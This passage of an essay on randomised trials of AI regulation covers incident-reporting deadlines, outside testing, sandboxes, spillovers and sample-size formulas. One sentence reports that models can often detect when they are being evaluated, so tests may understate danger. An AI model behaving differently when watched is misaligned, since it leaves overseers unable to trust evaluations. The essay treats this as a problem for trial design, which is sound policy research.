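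Casper and colleagues want much the same things. Their 15 goals include registering models, independent risk assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. They call these process regulation, which governs how developers work and what they write down, whereas substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems. Requiring a nutrition label on food is process regulation, and banning an ingredient is substantive. They concede that ignorance can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to introduce process regulation sooner. This is close to the view that only highly committal policy needs a high standard of evidence. The remaining dispute is mostly about how soon to restrict the models themselves and how far to trust the people who ask for more research.

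*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) provides some data on trust, drawn from 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than others did, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and more law. One theory holds that industries capture their regulators by burying them in technical material, which would lead us to expect businesses to cite the most sources.

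But public comments are only one channel, and what companies withhold may matter more than what they submit. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the independent evaluator METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the information could speed up other AI developers. That may be a good reason, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the assessment's conclusion.

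A third position tries to avoid the dispute with commitments of the form "if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place". Transformer, a publication on AI policy, defended these during the debate over SB 1047, arguing that nobody should want to wait for evidence of a catastrophe. Instead, evidence that a model has a dangerous ability triggers the safeguard, and if the ability never appears, companies have only had to write a plan and run tests. Such commitments settle when a safeguard should start, but somebody still has to find out whether Y works against X.

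The whole debate leaves open whether the proposed rules work. Casper and colleagues are right that a government doesn't need to wait for proof of danger before requiring incident reports, but this doesn't show that incident reports work, or that one set of reporting rules is as good as another. Requiring reports from every company at once, as California did, also leaves no control group. Outside evaluation and incident reporting are both on Casper and colleagues' list of 15, so the case for adopting a rule immediately is strongest for the two kinds of rule that someone might most want to test.

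### Rules that seem too obvious to test

Some people object that certain safety measures plainly work and testing them would be absurd. They usually cite a satirical paper, *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*, in which Smith and Pell (2003) searched the medical literature, found no randomised trials of parachutes, and suggested that the keenest advocates of evidence-based medicine volunteer for one.

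The serious point is that an effect can be too large for bias or chance to explain. Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, tried to work out how large. In one of their examples, a child has a bead stuck high in one nostril. The child's mother closes the other nostril and blows into the child's mouth, and the bead comes out within ten seconds. If it had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed put for 720 periods of ten seconds. Counting half a removal over those two hours, to avoid dividing by zero, the rate of removal rose by a factor of:

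1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 720) = 1,440

"When are randomised trials unnecessary? Picking signal from noise" proposes that an effect is very likely real if the rate changes more than tenfold and chance would produce such a difference less than 1% of the time. The evidence is stronger if the condition was stable beforehand and the change came quickly. A twofold difference is not enough. Observational studies of hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene found differences of about that size and badly misled doctors.

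Very few rules for organisations have close to a tenfold effect. Kenya's inspections raised the average safety score by about 15%, and Medicare's payment rule cut bills by 3%. AI also lacks a stable background, since the number and type of incidents change with every generation of models. The exceptions are rules that remove the means of doing harm. A model with no network connection cannot break into another company's computers, and nobody needs a trial to establish that. But the parachute argument does not cover whether companies would comply with a rule to disconnect their models during testing.

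Doctors have also been poor judges of which practices, like parachutes, work too obviously to need a trial. By early 2016, doctors and other researchers had compared at least 35 medical practices to parachutes in print. Trials of 22 of these practices were complete, under way, halted or planned. Of those 22, six had shown a clear benefit, five had failed, and the rest had mixed results or none yet.

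The joke's sequel, *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft* (2018), is about who takes part in trials. Its 23 participants jumped from parked aircraft, wearing either a parachute or an empty backpack. The average drop was 0.6 metres, and nobody in either group was hurt. People who would have been in more danger had declined to enrol. A voluntary trial of outside testing could have the same problem if it attracted mainly the AI companies that expected the testers to find nothing. It would then show little benefit, and the result would not show whether testing would help at the companies that stayed out.

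### What a trial is worth

For rules whose effects are uncertain, a simple calculation shows when a trial is worth the delay. Suppose a government is choosing a rule for the next ten years and thinks there is a 50% chance that it works. If it works, it prevents 30 units of harm a year, and if not, it prevents none. It costs 10 units a year either way. A trial would take two years and reveal for certain whether the rule works, and the trial itself costs nothing. The government has three options:

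- **Adopt the rule everywhere at once.** The expected benefit is 15 a year (half of 30) and the cost is 10, so the net gain is 5 a year, or 50 over ten years.
- **Wait for the trial.** The trial uses so few units that they don't affect the totals, so nothing is gained for two years. Then there is a 50% chance that the rule turns out to work and yields 20 a year for eight years, and otherwise the government drops it. The expected gain is 0.5 × 8 × 20 = 80.
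- **Cover half the units during the trial.** This adds the expected gain of 5 a year, for two years, on half the units. The total is 80 + 5 = 85.

The ranking changes if the rule costs only 2 a year:

| Yearly cost of the rule | Adopt at once | Wait for the trial | Cover half during the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 80 | 85 |
| 2 | 130 | 112 | 125 |

The trial that covers half the units gives up some protection for two years compared with adopting the rule at once, a loss worth 15 minus the yearly cost. It also has a 50% chance of saving the government from paying for a useless rule for eight years, and that chance is worth 4 times the yearly cost. The loss and the gain are equal when the rule costs 3 a year. The government should adopt the rule at once if it costs less than that, but the trial is better if it costs more.

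So Casper and colleagues are right about rules that really are cheap compared with the harm they might prevent. But testing the cheap rule first loses only 5 units out of 130, while adopting the expensive rule untested loses 35 out of 85. Governments usually don't know what a rule will cost, which gives them some reason to prefer a trial.

The example leaves out several things that matter in practice. The next table shows what some of them do to the rule that costs 10 a year:

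| Change to the example | Adopt at once | Wait for the trial | Cover half during the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 80 | 85 |
| A working rule also prevents a 2% yearly risk of a disaster costing 5,000 | 550 | 480 | 535 |
| If the rule fails, it stays in force where it already applied | 50 | 80 | 65 |
| Half of trials are inconclusive, and the government then adopts the rule | 50 | 60 | 65 |
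| Half of trials are inconclusive, and the government then drops the rule | 50 | 40 | 45 |

#### Irreversible harm

The possible disaster adds 100 a year to the value of a working rule, which makes adopting it at once the best option even though it is expensive. If anything, the figures understate the case for immediate adoption, because adding up averages assumes that enough small gains could make up for a catastrophe, and they cannot make up for deaths. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) defends unequal standards of proof on similar grounds, since money spent on a useless system is a limited loss, while an unsafe system can do harm that outweighs any plausible benefit.

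This reasoning will justify almost any rule if someone imagines a large enough disaster. The result also depends on the 50% chance that the rule works. If that chance is only 5%, adopting at once loses 35 units on average and waiting for the trial gains 48. Someone who wants to skip the trial because of a possible catastrophe therefore has to explain both how bad it would be and how the rule would prevent it.

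#### Repeal and delay

If governments always noticed that a rule had failed and repealed it after two years, adopting at once would yield 90 and beat both of the other options. But to beat the trial that covers half the units, the chance of both noticing and repealing would have to be above 87.5%. A chance that high is optimistic when every company is under the rule, leaving no control group. After two years, companies have also paid for compliance systems, an office exists to run the scheme, and its supporters can say that things would have been worse without it.

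A trial can have the same problem on a smaller scale. If the government cannot withdraw a failed rule from the half that already had it, the trial's value drops from 85 to 65, and the government would have done better to leave everyone uncovered. An expiry date in the original rule would prevent this.

Waiting has a comparable weakness, because lawmakers must still pass a law after a successful trial. Transformer warned that legislation begun only after a model had crossed a danger threshold could take another 24 months. If legislation took that long after a trial, the value of waiting would fall from 80 to 60.

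#### Inconclusive trials

Many trials end without a clear answer, as the Oregon trial did on blood sugar. In the example, a trial with a 50% chance of an unclear result is worth 65 if the government would adopt the rule after such a result, and 45 if it would drop the rule. Adopting the rule at once is worth more than 45. For the rule that costs 2 a year, the gap is wider: the trial is worth 121 if the government would adopt the rule after an unclear result and 69 if it would drop it.

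The government can therefore lose more by misreading an unclear result than by never running the trial. The easiest mistake is to treat "no significant effect" as "does not work", and for a cheap rule it is also the most harmful. For such a rule, the government should announce before the trial that it will adopt the rule unless the results show that the rule fails.

### How long a result stays true

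The calculation also assumes that a trial's result will hold for the remaining eight years, which is often reasonable in health policy but may not be in AI.

In Kenya, 21 months passed between the first inspection, in November 2016, and the last measurement. Including design and analysis, the project took about a decade. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of task AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs, is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow about 57 times over 21 months. A company whose models could handle an hour's work at the start of the trial might have models that can handle more than a week's work by the end.

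The pace is also hard to predict. METR (2026) had put the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025, so someone planning a 21-month trial on that basis would have expected eightfold growth. The pace may increase still further. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR, in its November assessment, found Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

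Not everything about AI changes at this rate, however. METR's measure mostly covers tasks whose answers a computer can check, and models are weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing evaluations is part of the work that a testing rule would require.

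In this example, the best choice depends heavily on how long the trial's result stays useful. Suppose that after some date AI has changed so much that the result no longer helps, and all three options do equally well from then on. For the rule that costs 10 a year, covering half the units during a trial beats adopting at once only if the result stays useful for more than a year after the trial ends. For the rule that costs 2, it would have to stay useful for more than 13 years, and no finding about AI is likely to last that long. *The AI Evaluability Gap* recommends treating how quickly evidence ages as a basic part of the design. For a trial, this means estimating the lifespan of the result before deciding to run it.

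How long a trial's findings stay valid depends on what the trial measures. Kenya's trial measured precautions and relied on other research to show that they prevent infections. This works because the link between those precautions and infections hardly changes. A sterile needle prevented infections in 2018 for the same reasons as in 2016. In AI, the link between a precaution and the harm can change during the trial. A finding that a particular test exposes dangerous behaviour in this year's models is the kind that goes out of date soonest. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that models could often detect when they were being evaluated, which could lead a test to understate the danger. A test that worked well in the first month of a trial might miss the same behaviour in models released by the final month.

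Findings about how organisations behave should last longer. Whether a company delays a release after an outside tester reports a serious problem depends on its managers, its competitors and the penalties it faces. Whether it sends fuller incident reports when it has 15 days instead of 72 hours depends largely on how long its engineers need to investigate and its lawyers need to approve the text. Even these findings could become outdated. If AI agents came to do most of the investigating, 72 hours might be enough, even if an earlier trial had found that 15 days worked better.

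If a trial showed that outside testers catch dangers the developer missed, it would be harder to say how long that finding would hold. Both sides will have better tools in two years, so the number of dangers each finds will change, but the finding could still hold if outsiders kept the same advantage. They might lose it if, for example, developers used new models internally for months before letting anyone else see them. Later readers could judge this better if the trial recorded how much access the testers had and how they found each problem, as well as how many problems they found.

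The decision also depends on how the rule is worded. If the rule names a particular test, the trial evaluates that test, which may be obsolete before the results are out. A rule that requires testing by the best available methods will age more slowly, but what companies do to comply will change during the trial, so it will be harder to say which version of the rule produced the result.

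## Choosing the comparison and what to assign at random

To test a rule, a government has to turn it into a question it can answer by comparing groups. The question should specify the measure, the alternative and the outcome. For example, "Does outside testing make AI safer?" is too broad, but a trial could test whether developers fix more serious faults when outsiders test a model for four weeks before release than they would without that testing.

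### Finding the step in doubt

Most safety rules work through a chain of steps, and each one can fail. A requirement for outside testing prevents harm only if all of these things happen:

1. The developer gives the testers enough access to do useful work.
2. The testers find a danger that the developer missed.
3. The developer fixes the problem or delays the release.
4. The danger would otherwise have hurt someone.

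Suppose the first step succeeds for 90% of releases, the second for 20% of those, the third for half of those and the fourth for a tenth of those. The rule then prevents harm in 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.9% of releases, which is the change researchers would have to detect if they counted harms. If they stopped at the third step and counted dangers fixed before release, they would be looking for something that happens in 9% of releases.

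A trial should test a step that people disagree about and whose result would change the decision. An official can find out whether testers received access by asking them, without a trial. The fourth step, like the link between clean equipment and infections in Kenya, is mostly a matter for separate research. A control group helps most with the second and third steps, because a developer might have found and fixed the same fault a week later without an outsider's help.

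In incident reporting, someone has to notice an incident, report it, and then someone has to act on the report. A shorter deadline could bring reports in sooner but make them harder to act on, if they contain less. A trial of deadlines therefore has to measure both the speed and the content of reports.

Testing one step also limits what can be concluded from the result. In a medical example from *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), a trial may show that AI-written summaries save doctors time without showing that they preserve the clinical meaning.

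### Choosing what to compare the rule with

The control group can have no rule, the existing rule or another version of the new one. The NSW Productivity and Equality Commission's *Smarter regulation through experiments* (2025), a guide for regulators in the Australian state of New South Wales, defines a regulatory experiment as a test of a new scheme or process against existing or possible alternatives. Many definitions don't require a comparison, so they cover any trial run of something new.

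One of the guide's examples uses two kinds of comparison. Family doctors in Australia who prescribed unusually many antibiotics received either no letter, a plain educational letter from the Chief Medical Officer, or one of three letters that also compared their prescribing with that of other doctors. Over six months, doctors sent the plain letter prescribed 3.2% less than those sent no letter, and doctors sent the other three prescribed between 9.3% and 12.3% less. Comparing the letters with no letter showed that writing to doctors was worthwhile. Comparing the letters with each other showed that the plain version was a poor choice, but the results for the other three were too close to show which was best.

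A trial that compares only versions of a rule can also miss that none of them works. When Australian officials tested energy labels on a shopping website, they compared the existing label, a redesigned one and no label. Neither label changed what customers bought. Without the no-label group, the officials would have learned only that the redesign was no better than the original, and they might have kept the labelling rule in the belief that it worked.

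Even so, the easier trial to run is often one in which every company must meet a minimum standard and the lottery decides which ones must do more. The trials of doctors' working hours did this by keeping the 80-hour weekly limit for everyone. During the COVID-19 pandemic, New South Wales could hardly leave people who were waiting for a test result without instructions, so it compared its usual briefing on self-isolation with an enhanced briefing and a handout. With the new version, 92.5% reported staying at home, compared with 89.5% with the old.

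Setting a minimum requirement for both groups also has practical advantages in trials of AI rules. Companies with no duty to report incidents will send few reports, so a trial comparing reporting with no reporting would have little data to compare unless researchers collect it some other way. If one group must report within 72 hours and the other within 15 days, both send reports. Companies are also less likely to fight a small difference in their obligations than a large one, although the government still needs legal authority to treat them differently. However, small differences between rules usually produce small differences in results, which are harder to detect.

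### Deciding in advance what each result will mean

Before the trial starts, the government should write down what it will do after each plausible result. For a trial of reporting deadlines, the plan might look like this, with "complete" meaning that reports contain at least 90% as many of the required facts as those from the 15-day group:

| Result 30 days after each incident | Decision |
|---|---|
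| The 72-hour reports came sooner and are complete | Adopt 72 hours |
| The 72-hour reports came sooner but are not complete | Require a short notice within 72 hours and a full report within 15 days |
| Companies with 72 hours reported clearly fewer incidents | Adopt 15 days |

Writing the plan often reveals a flaw in the trial. In this trial, the second decision leads to a rule that neither group has tried, like the ACGME's 2017 shift limit. A government that notices this beforehand can add a third group to test the combined rule.

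The plan must also set how strong the evidence has to be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) requires a p-value below 0.005 for new causal claims, while many fields accept 0.05. The stricter threshold makes sense for scientific claims, where researchers can wait for more data, but an agency that has to set some deadline has less freedom to wait. If two deadlines cost about the same, the agency should choose the one that did better in the trial, even if the difference could well be due to chance. A strict standard is more useful when one option costs much more than the other or would be hard to reverse.

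### Why a regulatory sandbox is not a trial of a rule

Governments already run regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out new products under supervision with some existing rules relaxed. These can sound like trials of AI rules, but they test the products. Brennen and Perault (2024), in *Experimenting with experimentation*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, call a sandbox the inverse of a policy experiment, which tests a new rule on existing products.

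One proposed design, the "policy product trial", tests a new product and a new rule together. This might help companies and regulators understand each other, but it makes results harder to interpret. If a new chatbot under a new liability rule draws fewer complaints, the improvement could come from the chatbot or the rule.

In *Translating Tech Policy Experimentation Into Practice*, a companion article on the legal site Lawfare, Perault and Brennen turned these ideas into four model bills for American states. Two would create sandboxes, one for tools against online violence and one for letting users choose how platforms moderate content. The third, a hybrid, would shield companies from some liability for what their generative AI produces. The fourth, on systems that check users' ages, is the only one they call a policy experiment.

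Even that bill would not produce a controlled comparison, because it includes no random assignment and no control group. Suppliers and platforms would apply for certification and pay a $1,000 fee, and an 11-person working group would certify those that met its criteria. The participants would then report on complaints, effectiveness and children's welfare. If certified systems turned out to be more accurate than others, the reason might be that suppliers of accurate systems were more likely to apply.

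A small change would fix this. The working group could certify a randomly chosen half of the qualifying applicants at once and the rest a year later, collecting the same data from both halves in the meantime. It could then compare them to see whether certification changed how suppliers ran their systems or how many platforms used them. The bill already has other features that a trial needs, including a commitment by participants to share data and an expiry date after four years (two in the Brookings version of the proposal).

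The European Union's sandboxes have a similar gap. Article 57 of the EU's AI Act (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*) requires every member state to have at least one sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027. A company agrees a plan with the national authority and tests its AI system for a limited time, then the authority writes an exit report. If the company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it pays no administrative fines for breaking the Act, but it remains liable for any damage to other people.

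The original deadline was August 2026. When EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone it, only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox, according to *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* in The Regulatory Review. Spain opened its sandbox in 2025 with 12 high-risk AI systems, and in December of that year its authority published guidelines based on the first experience, according to Marcelin (2026) in *AI regulatory sandboxes*.

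A regulator can learn a good deal from 12 systems about which requirements confuse companies and how long compliance takes, but not whether the requirements prevent harm. Under the European Commission's *Article 58*, companies join voluntarily, and authorities choose among them using eligibility and selection criteria. Other companies may not see the lessons, because an authority can publish a participant's exit report only if that participant agrees.

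The best-known evidence for sandboxes comes from Britain, where the Financial Conduct Authority opened one for financial firms in 2016. Brennen and Perault cite a study which suggests that firms in it raised 15% more capital over the following two years. Capital raised measures investors' interest, which has no clear connection to safety. The authority also chose the firms, so investors may have been responding partly to its judgement of them.

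A sandbox could still be a useful place for a trial because it gives a regulator supervised firms and legal room to vary the rules. The NSW Productivity and Equality Commission notes that sandboxes can contain randomised trials. The regulator would randomly assign each participant to follow one version of a requirement. On 4 December 2026, EU governments agreed on common sandbox principles that encourage joint guidance on evaluation, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). That guidance could recommend random assignment, although 12 participants would be too few to answer most questions.

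### Choosing the unit of assignment

The unit of assignment, the thing drawn by lot, need not be the organisation that the rule binds. A law may apply to a company while the lottery picks some of its products. The numbers here are rough estimates, mostly for the United States:

| Unit | How many | Likely spillovers | Rules that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | About 10 large ones | They read each other's safety documents and hire each other's staff | Very few |
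| Firms that deploy AI | Hundreds of thousands | A supplier changes its product for one customer, then for all | Staff training, human checks, incident reporting |
| Public agencies | Hundreds of federal agencies, about 90,000 local governments | Agencies share suppliers and contracts | Testing before purchase, public registers of AI use |
| Product releases | Dozens a year from large developers | A developer applies what it learned to its next model | Outside testing, longer testing periods |
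| Audits | About 10 a year under Illinois's law from 2028 | Auditors carry methods from one client to another | Who picks the auditor, what the audit covers |
| Individual incident reports | A few critical ones a year, perhaps thousands under a wider definition | The same staff write and read reports in both groups | Follow-up questions, investigations |
| User accounts | Hundreds of millions | Users open second accounts or switch to another service | Warnings, age checks, usage limits |
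| Regions | 50 states, about 3,100 counties; 27 EU countries | Companies release the same product everywhere | Inspection of local firms that use AI |

Lawmakers most want to regulate frontier developers, but these companies are the least suitable units to randomise. With five companies in each group, the result would be convincing only if nearly every company under the rule did better than nearly every company outside it. The companies also differ greatly in size, so one bad year at the largest could outweigh the results from all the others. A trial of these developers will usually have to randomise something smaller, such as their releases or the reports they send.

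Firms that deploy AI are far more numerous. More than 180 organisations had signed the EU's voluntary code on AI transparency by the end of July 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). That would be enough for some trials, though results from volunteers may not apply to other organisations.

Smaller units usually give a trial more statistical power but also more spillover, as in Kenya. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which deals mainly with trials that give some people access to AI and withhold it from others, recommends matching the unit to the way participants affect one another. For example, if colleagues share what they learn, a trial should assign whole teams. For an AI rule, researchers should work out how the benefit could spread, then choose the smallest unit that would keep most of it from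 reaching other units.

Whether it makes sense to assign user accounts at random depends on whom the rule protects. A warning that a chatbot's medical advice may be wrong mostly affects the person who reads it, so a company can show it to a random half of its accounts. A limit on using AI to write fraudulent emails protects people who may have no account, so comparing the two groups of accounts could miss their losses. A fraudster blocked by the limit can also open another account, possibly one without it.

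The timing of the lottery also matters, because a developer that knows its next major release will need outside testing might call the release a minor update or bring it forward. The regulator can prevent some of this by requiring developers to register releases before the lottery. Similarly, an agency can randomly choose which incident reports to investigate after they arrive, but it can't wait until then to assign reporting deadlines, because a deadline may affect whether a company reports at all.

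### When spillovers hide half the effect

Suppose 200 companies use AI agents for customer service, and each has 20 incidents a year in which an agent reveals private data. A new rule requires safeguards that reduce the number to 12, so its true effect is 8 fewer incidents per company each year. A lottery puts 100 companies under the rule. Half of the control companies then hear about the safeguards from their suppliers and install them too.

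| Group | Companies | Incidents per company |
|---|---|---|
| Under the rule | 100 | 12 |
| Control, copied the safeguards | 50 | 12 |
| Control, did not copy | 50 | 20 |
| Control, all | 100 | 16 |

The trial's estimate is 12 − 16 = −4 incidents per company, half the true effect of −8. If complying with the rule costs a company as much as six incidents do, a government relying on this estimate would drop a rule that was worth having. The rule prevented 1,200 incidents, 800 at the companies under it and 400 at those that copied it. Multiplying the trial's estimate by the 100 companies under the rule would give only 400.

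If researchers record which companies installed the safeguards, they can make the same correction as for the hospitals that refused an inspector. All of the assigned group and half of the control group installed them, a difference of 0.5, so the corrected effect is −4 ÷ 0.5 = −8 if the rule works only through the safeguards.

However, −8 is the effect of the safeguards, and it equals the effect of the rule only if the control companies copied the safeguards because of the rule. If those companies would have installed them anyway, the rule changes the behaviour of only half the companies, and −4 is the right answer for the government. We cannot tell from the data in the table which case applies.

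A two-stage lottery can show whether companies outside the rule installed the safeguards because of it or would have done so anyway. Researchers first randomly choose some industries in which no company will be under the rule, then randomly assign half of the companies in the other industries to it. If companies in the untouched industries average 20 incidents, against 12 for companies under the rule, the rule led other companies to copy the safeguards, and its true effect is 8 fewer incidents per company. If companies in the untouched industries average 16, many companies were installing the safeguards regardless of the rule. This method works only if news of the safeguards stays mostly within an industry, which is more plausible for banks and hospitals than for AI developers.

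Spillovers can also make a useless rule look good. If a rule drives four attempted frauds a year from each assigned company to a control company, attempts per company fall from 20 to 16 in the assigned group and rise from 20 to 24 in the control group. The estimated effect is then −8, although the total has not changed. Researchers therefore need to predict the direction of a spillover, and should not assume that it always makes them underestimate the effect.

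### Designs for different constraints

#### Cluster trials

A cluster trial could involve 60 city governments that use AI to recommend decisions on benefit claims. In 30 of them, chosen at random, a caseworker would have to re-examine every refusal the AI recommends. Independent reviewers would then check 200 claims in each of the 60 cities for mistakes.

Assigning individual claims would be a poor alternative, because a caseworker who learned to spot the system's errors in one claim would look for them in the next. But when whole cities are assigned, 12,000 claims provide less information than 12,000 independent observations would. If some cities make far more mistakes than others, checking more claims in the same city adds little, and the trial is closer to one with 60 observations. The intra-cluster correlation, the share of the variation that lies between cities, measures the size of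 this problem.

#### Stepped rollouts

In a stepped rollout, every unit eventually gets the rule, in an order chosen by lottery. The design suits an agency that intends to adopt a rule but lacks the staff to enforce it everywhere at once. For example, a state with few inspectors might phase in inspections of 80 firms that use AI agents, starting with 20 firms in the second quarter of the trial and adding 20 more each quarter.

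The danger is that time and the rule advance together. Suppose incidents would rise by two per firm each quarter as firms use more agents, and that inspection prevents three:

| Incidents per firm | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet inspected | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | none left |
| Inspected | none yet | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 |

Weighted by the number of firms, the uninspected quarters average 12 incidents and the inspected quarters average 13. This makes inspection look slightly harmful, because most of the inspected quarters came late, when incidents were more common. Comparing firms within the same quarter gives the correct effect of −3 incidents each time.

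Only quarters 2 to 4 contribute to that comparison, and no control group remains after quarter 4. A stepped rollout therefore provides little evidence about long-term effects. Its results are also hard to interpret if the rule becomes more or less effective during the trial, which is likely when new AI models appear every few months.

#### Factorial trials

A factorial trial tests two changes at once by assigning every combination of them. An agency could divide 400 firms that must report AI incidents into four groups of 100:

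| | Free-text form | Checklist form |
|---|---|---|
| **72 hours** | 100 firms | 100 firms |
| **15 days** | 100 firms | 100 firms |

The agency tests the deadlines by comparing the 200 firms in the top row with the 200 in the bottom row, and tests the forms by comparing the two columns. Both comparisons use all 400 firms, whereas two separate trials would have had 200 firms each. The New South Wales trial of self-isolation briefings could have used this design. It changed the briefing and added a handout at the same time, so its result does not show which change helped.

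The two changes may also affect each other. A checklist might help only when firms have little time, and then its average effect across both deadlines describes neither one well. The margin of error for how much one change alters the other's effect is twice as large as for the effect of the deadline or the form alone, so the agency would need about four times as many firms for the same precision. Factorial trials work best when there is good reason to expect the two changes to act independently.

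The same design could fix the policy product trial. If some companies tested the new product under the old rule and others kept the old product under the new rule, researchers could separate the effect of the product from the effect of the rule.

#### Alternating periods

When there are too few organisations to form two groups, one organisation can switch between two rules. For example, a large developer might let its AI agents log in to outside computer systems while human reviewers check a tenth of the attempts, and a regulator might want to know whether reviewers should have to approve every attempt. For each pair of weeks in a year, a coin toss could decide which week requires full approval and which keeps the existing practice. This would give 26 comparisons within one company. Because the weeks in each pair are close together, slow trends have little effect on the difference between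 them.

Alternating between rules from week to week works only if a rule's effect stops soon after the rule does. If reviewers notice a flaw during a strict week and engineers repair it for good, the following weeks will be safer under either rule, and the trial will understate the strict rule's benefit. Leaving out data from the first day or two of each week accounts for short delays, but not for permanent repairs. The design therefore suits monitoring, alerts and staffing levels much better than testing before release, which is meant to produce lasting repairs.

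Introducing a new model partway through a pair would also spoil the comparison. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version during a trial. Few companies would freeze a commercial product for a year, but many could postpone an update for a week until a pair is complete.

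## Calculating whether the trial can detect an effect

Once a government has chosen its units, it can calculate how likely a trial is to detect the effect it is looking for. Take the 60 city governments that use AI to recommend decisions on benefit claims, and suppose that 10% of their decisions are wrong. Officials hope to cut this to 7% by having a caseworker re-examine every refusal. If the lottery assigned claims one at a time, each group would need this many:

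n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.07, the formula gives 1,353 claims. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)² and reflects two conventions. The 1.96 limits the total chance of a false alarm in either direction to 5% (a "two-sided" test), and the 0.84 gives 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many claims.

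In that example, though, the lottery assigns whole cities, which makes the formula too optimistic.

### Many measurements from each organisation

The design effect measures how much information a cluster trial loses because measurements from the same cluster resemble each other:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of measurements per cluster and ρ is the intra-cluster correlation. Dividing the total number of measurements by the design effect gives the number of independent measurements that would carry the same information. With 200 claims from each of the 60 cities and ρ = 0.01, the design effect is 2.99, so the 12,000 claims are equivalent to about 4,000 independent ones, or 2,000 per group, which is comfortably more than 1,353. With ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 10.95 and the same claims are equivalent to only about 550 independent ones per group.

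Checking more claims in each city would not give the trial enough power. A city never provides more information than 1/ρ independent claims, which is 20 when ρ = 0.05, so 30 cities never provide more than 600 independent claims would. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) gives a quick check that the number of clusters in each group must exceed n × ρ, which here is 1,353 × 0.05, or about 68 cities per group. The paper applies this check to a British trial of breastfeeding support that had 20 midwifery teams per group and aimed to raise the breastfeeding rate from 40% to 50%. If ρ was 0.005, 22 women per team would be enough to detect that increase, but if ρ was 0.07, no number of women would be enough, and the smallest increase the trial could reliably detect was about 12 percentage points.

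Trials of rules are likely to have a high ρ. Chondros, Ukoumunne and colleagues report in *When should matching be used in the design of cluster randomised trials?* that typical values in primary care run from 0.001 to 0.05 for patients' health, but from 0.1 to 0.3 for measures of process, such as whether staff follow a procedure. An AI company's procedures probably apply to most of its products, so measuring more products at the same company may add little information.

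A trial loses still more information when its clusters differ in size. If cities averaged 200 claims each, with a standard deviation also of 200, the design effect would rise from 2.99 to 4.99, according to a formula in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015).

#### The Danish hospital trial

A published value of ρ can also mislead. In a Danish trial, 23 hospitals received either announced or unannounced inspections. In the trial plan, *Unannounced or announced periodic hospital surveys*, Simonsen, Olesen and colleagues (2015) expected inspectors to find shortcomings in 5% of measurements at announced visits and 10% at unannounced ones. With about 700 measurements per hospital and ρ = 0.01, they calculated a power of 98%. *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reported no significant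 difference in how well the two groups met the standards, and a ρ of 0.11.

| | Planned ρ = 0.01 | Reported ρ = 0.11 | ρ = 0.014, implied by the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design effect, with 704 measurements per hospital | 8 | 78 | 11 |
| Independent measurements that 16,202 are worth | 2,018 | 207 | about 1,500 |
| Power to detect 5% against 10% | 98% | about 25% | over 90% |

The trial's results contradict the reported figure, which would mean the trial had a three in four chance of missing the effect it was designed to detect. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the trial's estimate, was 0.98 percentage points. It would have been about 0.30 if all 16,202 measurements had been independent. Squaring the ratio of the two gives a design effect of about 11. A design effect of 78 would have produced a standard error of 2.6 points.

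The likely explanation is that 0.11 is on the wrong scale. Martin, Girling and colleagues (2016), in *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials*, warn that for yes-or-no outcomes, some statistical software reports the correlation on a hidden continuous scale, and that this number should not be used to calculate the design effect. They name Stata, which the Danish team used. Shortcomings appeared in about 4% of measurements, so if 0.11 is on that scale, it converts to an ordinary ρ of roughly 0.015 to 0.02, close to the value the standard error implies.

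The 98% was therefore probably only a little too high. Some doubt remains because the researchers estimated the standard error by resampling the hospitals 100 times, and 22 of those runs produced no result.

### Very few units

The usual formulas fail in a different way when only a few units are subject to a measure. In *Inference with few treated units*, Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) simulated a trial that compared three such units with 100 controls, where the measure had no effect. A standard test that should wrongly detect an effect 5% of the time did so 22% of the time.

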